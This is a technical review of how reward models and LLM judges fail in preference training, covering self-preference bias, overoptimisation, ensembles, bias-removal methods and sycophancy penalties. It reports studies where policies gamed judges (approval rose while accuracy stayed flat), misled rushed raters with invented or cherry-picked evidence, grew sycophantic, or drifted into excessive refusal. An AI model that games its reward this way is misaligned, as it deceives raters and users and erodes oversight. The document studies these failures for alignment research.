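Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark free-form answers to exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than the Llama model on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

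Training against such a judge can make the problem worse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a policy on its own verdicts on school mathematics. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers, so switching families would not have solved the problem. Zhou had suppressed the policy's written reasoning to keep accuracy low, and the gap between approval and accuracy was much smaller without this restriction. The judge rejected nearly all the wrong answers when it had to solve each problem before seeing the policy's solution, so its errors were not simply due to a lack of knowledge.

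Judges may also favour their own style, though the evidence is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of the eight judges ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used human labels as the standard and found that judges favoured their own model family in most cases. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of answers of roughly equal quality, and eight favoured their own answers while nine favoured the other model's. *M-GATE* (2026) compared three judges of translations and, after controlling for quality, found a small self-preference, mostly in Google's judge.

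Some of a model's apparent preference for its own output may come from repeating the same error. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked model judges whether programs would pass particular tests. When a program failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written it as it was if an unrelated model had. These mistakes were rare, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. A model that misread the problem when writing the program could easily misread it again when judging.

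Language models used as judges seem to prefer machine-written text in general more strongly than they prefer their own. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older language models chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. Across products, films and research papers, judges chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and notes that the result bears on its business.

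Much of this matters less for training than for ranking rival models. When a judge grades several answers from one policy, a bonus for that policy's style goes to all of them and cancels, like the arbitrary constant in a preference model's scores. The bonus does harm if it is larger for the policy's most typical answers. Żatuchin cites a study which found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Suppose the judge is the starting policy itself and adds $k \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ to each score. Among otherwise equal answers, the ideal policy is then proportional to

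$$\pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + k/\beta}.$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the starting policy gives one of them 70% of the time. If $k = \beta$, that answer's share rises to 84% only because it is familiar.

Training the judge does not guarantee safety either. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a policy optimised against a judge that had been trained to write a verdict before giving scores. On tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the Indian-language source text.

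### What a separate model adds

Developers can examine a separate preference model before any policy exists. They can have it score every word in its vocabulary, pad a correct answer to see whether the score changes, or measure how widely the model's scores vary. They can also use it to label new answers from a policy, which they cannot do with a fixed set of comparisons.

A separate preference model adds a second fitting step with its own errors, and it goes out of date as the policy's answers move away from the ones the model was trained on. The comparisons used for DPO go out of date in the same way. The particular danger of a separate model is that people reuse it, assuming that a model that trained one good policy will train another.

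McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this assumption on a simulated running robot. They fitted a reward function to comparisons while a first policy trained on it, then froze the reward function and trained new policies from scratch. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so they contained no rater bias. With the same number of comparisons, training the first policy for eight million steps instead of one million improved its performance but made the new policies perform worse. The researchers suspect that the better policy supplied mostly good runs to compare, so the reward function learned little about the clumsy behaviour every new policy starts with.

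In a second experiment, the first policy mostly stayed in one of two rooms, and the reward function sometimes gave high values to places in the other room that the data did not cover. Some new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward functions prevented these failures. The first policy performed equally well with one reward function or five, so its success did not reveal the problem.

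These environments are simple, and a language model policy does not start from random behaviour, so the failures may be milder in practice. The closest evidence for language models comes from the PPO runs in *RewardBench 2*, where three high-scoring preference models barely improved a policy that came from a different version of their base model.

Training length also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the retraining test with reward functions that its researchers had corrected. New policies came close to the best possible result in simulations of traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the correction had taken. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the correction.

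## Attempts to correct a preference model's errors

Each way of correcting a preference model addresses a particular kind of error. Averaging several models cancels mistakes that differ from one model to the next. Collecting new comparisons corrects mistakes about answers that the AI system gives more often after training. If developers know of a bias, such as a preference for long answers, they can try to subtract its effect from the score.

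### Combining several preference models

An ensemble is a group of preference models that score the same answers. Suppose each model's errors have variance $\tau^2$, and a fraction $\rho$ of that variance comes from errors that all the models share. The average of $k$ models then has an error variance of

$$\rho\,\tau^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\tau^2}{k}.$$

In the earlier example with normal distributions, a single model whose errors vary as much as the true reward gets 71% of the gain that perfect scores would give. The average of five such models gets 91% if their errors are independent. If the models share half of their error variance, the average of five gets 79%, and adding more models can't raise this above 82%.

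Developers can also use the lowest score in the group, or subtract a penalty from the average when the models' scores differ. These rules protect better than plain averaging against rare, badly overrated answers. In the earlier example, a preference model overrates one answer in a thousand by 5 points, and the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ gives that answer 96% of the time. If only one model in five makes this error, averaging reduces the share to 0.7%, and taking the lowest score keeps it at 0.1%. If all five make the error, the share is 96% under either rule.

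The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores causes a problem when an ensemble uses its models' lowest score, but not when it uses their average. If one model's scores on a prompt all happen to be 10 points below the others', its score is always the lowest, and the ensemble gives the same result as that model alone. Developers therefore have to make the models' scores comparable before taking the lowest.

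*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a gold model to compare all three rules. For best-of-n, the researchers drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The lowest score and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average overoptimised when 25% of the training labels were noisy. With PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. Both did at least as well as a single model at every strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-n result covers only moderate optimisation, since 12,500 draws correspond to about 8.4 nats.

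Running several networks takes a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single network with three final layers that each give a score. The policy and the preference model had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and PPO ran for 15 passes over the data with three random seeds. With an ordinary preference model, the gold reward rose and then fell. It fell less with the network that had three final layers.

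Gold models cannot reveal errors that they share with the models under test. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) looked for shared errors among the preference models in an ensemble. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single preference model, and the separately pretrained ensembles generalised better.

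This is probably because members with the same base model inherit the same biases, and averaging doesn't remove them. Separate pretraining removes some of this overlap, but the members still learn the same rater biases and misleading clues to quality from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that every member made, so the ensemble made them too. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that one of these errors led policies to write longer summaries.

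*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves in general that, as an ensemble of preference models grows, the policy trained on its average converges to the ideal policy for the members' mean score. Any bias in that mean therefore carries over to the policy.

### Comparisons of the current policy's answers

Training moves the policy away from the answers in the comparison data, so developers can sample answers from the current policy, ask raters to compare them and retrain the preference model. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week.

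This works because optimisation makes the overrated answers common enough for raters to see. In the example above, 1,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers would include the overrated answer about twice. The ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ gives that answer 13% of the time, so 1,000 new comparisons would include it about 260 times.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites two studies that measured the drift. In one, the implicit scores of policies trained with DPO correlated weakly with length on the original comparison data but substantially on the policies' own answers. In the other, a weak AI judge graded answers against a rubric during training. Early in training, a panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, and later it rejected 65%.

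Razin, Wang and colleagues found that a preference model judges a policy's answers more accurately if it was trained on that policy's answers. This is the best recent evidence for matching the comparisons to the policy, but they used only the starting policy's answers, so they did not test repeated updates.

New answers do not help much if the old preference model labels them. In the story-writing experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, the gold rating still fell. The new labels have to come from a better source, and human raters are not always better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which policies learned to mislead raters who were short of time, for example by inventing or cherry-picking evidence. The raters' approval rose while correctness barely changed, so new comparisons from those raters would have rewarded the deception.

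Developers should probably keep the old comparisons too, because the robot experiments by McKinney and colleagues suggest that data from a good policy alone work poorly for training a new one.

### Removing a direction from the scorer

Developers can correct a known bias without new ratings. Fein and colleagues measured length, hedging and position biases, then tried to remove them by editing each network's internal summary of the answer.

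For length, they took correct solutions to mathematics problems, each in a concise and a verbose version. They averaged the summaries of the verbose versions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then removed from every summary $h$ the part that lies along $p$. If the last layer computes the score as $w \cdot h$, the corrected score is

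$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

Here $p \cdot h$ measures how strongly the network represents the answer as verbose, and $w \cdot p$ measures how much the preference model rewards or penalises verbosity. The correction therefore works whether the preference model favours or penalises verbosity, which matters because the older model favoured long answers and the newer ones penalised them.

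The table shows two effects in percentage points. The length gap is accuracy with verbose correct answers minus accuracy with concise ones, and the hedging loss is the drop in accuracy when the correct answer starts with an expression of doubt. Ideally, both are close to zero.

| Preference model | Length gap before | Length gap after | Hedging loss before | Hedging loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
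| DeBERTa (older) | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The hedging correction also weakened a preference the models should have. On school mathematics problems that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, it had always scored a plain correct answer above the hedged version. After the correction, it did so 60% of the time. The position bias was harder to remove. For the same model and subject, the gap between listing the correct option first and listing it last fell only from 24 points to 19.

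Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the length, position and hedging corrections combined. The researchers' statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so a meaningful decline would have passed.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the scores. For one Skywork model, the hedging correction cut the average lead of chosen over rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. A policy trained on the corrected scores at the same $\beta$ would change much less, roughly as if $\beta$ were four times as large. Fein and colleagues interpret the smaller lead as a sign that the correction removed spurious rewards, but developers would have to choose $\beta$ again before comparing the resulting policies.

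In a best-of-64 test, the length correction raised average accuracy on school mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from the older model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the newer ones changed by more than 0.2 points.

When AllenAI-Llama-8B could identify the right answer, it preferred the user's suggestion 99.6% of the time if the suggestion was right and 58% of the time if it was wrong. Fein and colleagues could not use this method to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. A single direction cannot easily separate the two kinds of agreement, because agreeing is a fault only when the user is mistaken. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular language models' styles as too entangled with content for this method to correct.

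### The smallest penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for sycophancy that acts on the reward and leaves the network alone. They look for the policy closest to the ideal one, as measured by KL divergence, among those that agree with a user's false belief no more often than the starting policy does. Their solution subtracts a penalty $\lambda(x)$ from the score of every answer that agrees with the false belief. In the notation used here,

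$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over its other answers. If $m_1$ is larger, the penalty multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by $m_0/m_1$. The two groups then have the same average weight, and agreement keeps its original share. Among the agreeing answers, and among the others, relative probabilities are the same as without the penalty.

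In the earlier two-answer example, the correct answer scores 1 and the flattering one scores 1.5. The 0.5-point penalty keeps the flattering answer at its original 20%. This stops sycophancy from rising, but accurate scores would reduce it to 8% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.5% at $\beta = 0.25$.

The right penalty can depend on how strong the optimisation is. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0.5 and 10% score 2. At $\beta = 1$ no penalty is needed, because $m_1$ is 2.2 and $m_0$ is 2.7. At $\beta = 0.25$, where optimisation is stronger, the few high-scoring answers account for most of $m_1$, and the penalty has to be 0.43 points.

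A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that stops agreement from rising on average. They tested neither version, but they point to an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from a preference model's score and reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling with up to 32 draws. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that this experiment did not measure the quality of the chosen answers.

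The main difficulty is building a detector that recognises when a user holds a false belief and when an answer endorses it. Users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and an answer can endorse a belief through selective framing. Suppose that in the two-answer example a tenth of the flattering answers are too subtle for the detector. The starting policy then flatters openly in 18% of its answers and subtly in 2%. With a 0.5-point penalty on open flattery, the ideal policy flatters 29% of the time at $\beta = 0.25$ and 80% at $\beta = 0.1$. Nearly all of the increase comes from subtle flattery.

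### A length penalty that made answers worse

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment in which a correction for one bias seems to have strengthened another. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and low-rank adaptation on prompts from UltraFeedback, using scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. For every 100 tokens in an answer, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its score. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run at $\beta = 0.02$.

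They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which require written answers. For TriviaQA, the policies also gave the likelihood that their answers were right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers matched the key.

| | Starting policy | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
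| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. With an 8-point penalty, the policy was also wrong more often on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% interval at 8 points runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The changes in sycophancy were not statistically significant.

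The researchers conclude that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. This is plausible, since hedges add length and Fein and colleagues found that the same preference model scores them lower. But stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and a preference for confidence does not explain why the policy got fewer answers right. The researchers did not check whether the preference model's scores depended more on confidence after training, or whether the policy had begun to decline questions. The experiment also covers only one policy, one preference model and one set of prompts. Its results are better evidence that the penalty did harm than that a preference for confidence caused the harm.

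### Why a fixed test set can miss the damage

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after it. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that this check cannot reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

The proof uses answers with three measurable features: length, confidence and quality. (The paper numbers the features instead of naming them.) The true reward equals quality, and the preference model's score is the sum of all three. The correction subtracts length from that score. In the test set, the three features are independent and normally distributed. In the starting policy's answers, they have the same spread, but length may be correlated with the other two. The correction then changes the ideal policy's average confidence by $-\rho_c/\beta$ and its average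 true reward by $-\rho_q/\beta$, where $\rho_c$ and $\rho_q$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality.

The table shows four starting policies at $\beta = 1$. All four rows have the same preference model, correction and test set, so their test-set results are identical.

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
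| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but confidence changes too |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The paper counts any increase or decrease in another irrelevant feature as substitution. In the third row confidence falls, so the result is not well described as a bias that has moved elsewhere. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, the same formula would make confidence rise.

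The theorem assumes that training reaches the ideal policy and that scores and features are bounded, so the proof cuts off the extreme tails of the normal distributions. The theorem shows that these four cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also requires test answers that do not come from the starting policy. If they do, a developer who knows $\beta$ can estimate the outcome by reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$, although the estimate is poor when optimisation favours answers that are rare in the sample.

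A second theorem shows that measurements on the optimised policies are enough. The developer trains one policy with the original scores and one with the corrected scores, then compares their average true reward and their averages for each irrelevant feature on a list. The proof assumes that no listed feature duplicates the others and that each can vary while the rest stay fixed. The result follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. In practice, the developer needs a substitute for the true reward, and the choice matters, since a developer who relied on MMLU in the length experiment would have seen no harm.

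The researchers also tested a published length correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. When they pooled answers to different prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length across five preference models from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the only ones best-of-n compares, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In a best-of-64 test on school mathematics, the correction lowered accuracy with AllenAI-Llama-8B from 71.5% to 67.9%.

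### What published corrections have measured

*Reward Bias Substitution* reviews 30 published works on correcting biases and finds that none has enough evidence to show success by the paper's standard. In five, the true reward, or a proxy for it, fell in at least one setting. Two of these five failures appeared only when the tests were repeated for the review. One was the correction by Fein and colleagues, which reduced the quality of the answers chosen with AllenAI-Llama-8B but improved it with the other four models. Another twelve works report better results from the optimised policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

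The standard is demanding, so many of the other 25 corrections may have worked without meeting it. But none of the 30 works measured confidence in the optimised policy, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

The researchers advise developers to test a correction on at least two starting policies with different origins, and to report the scale of the scores along with length, confidence and sycophancy. They have some evidence that length and sycophancy are linked, from 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic answers.

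Such tests can find changes only in the features that developers chose to measure. An earlier study cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* used the same form of length penalty when training three other language models with PPO. The models still got worse late in training. The researchers identified the fault as excessive refusal, which measurements of length, confidence and sycophancy could have missed.
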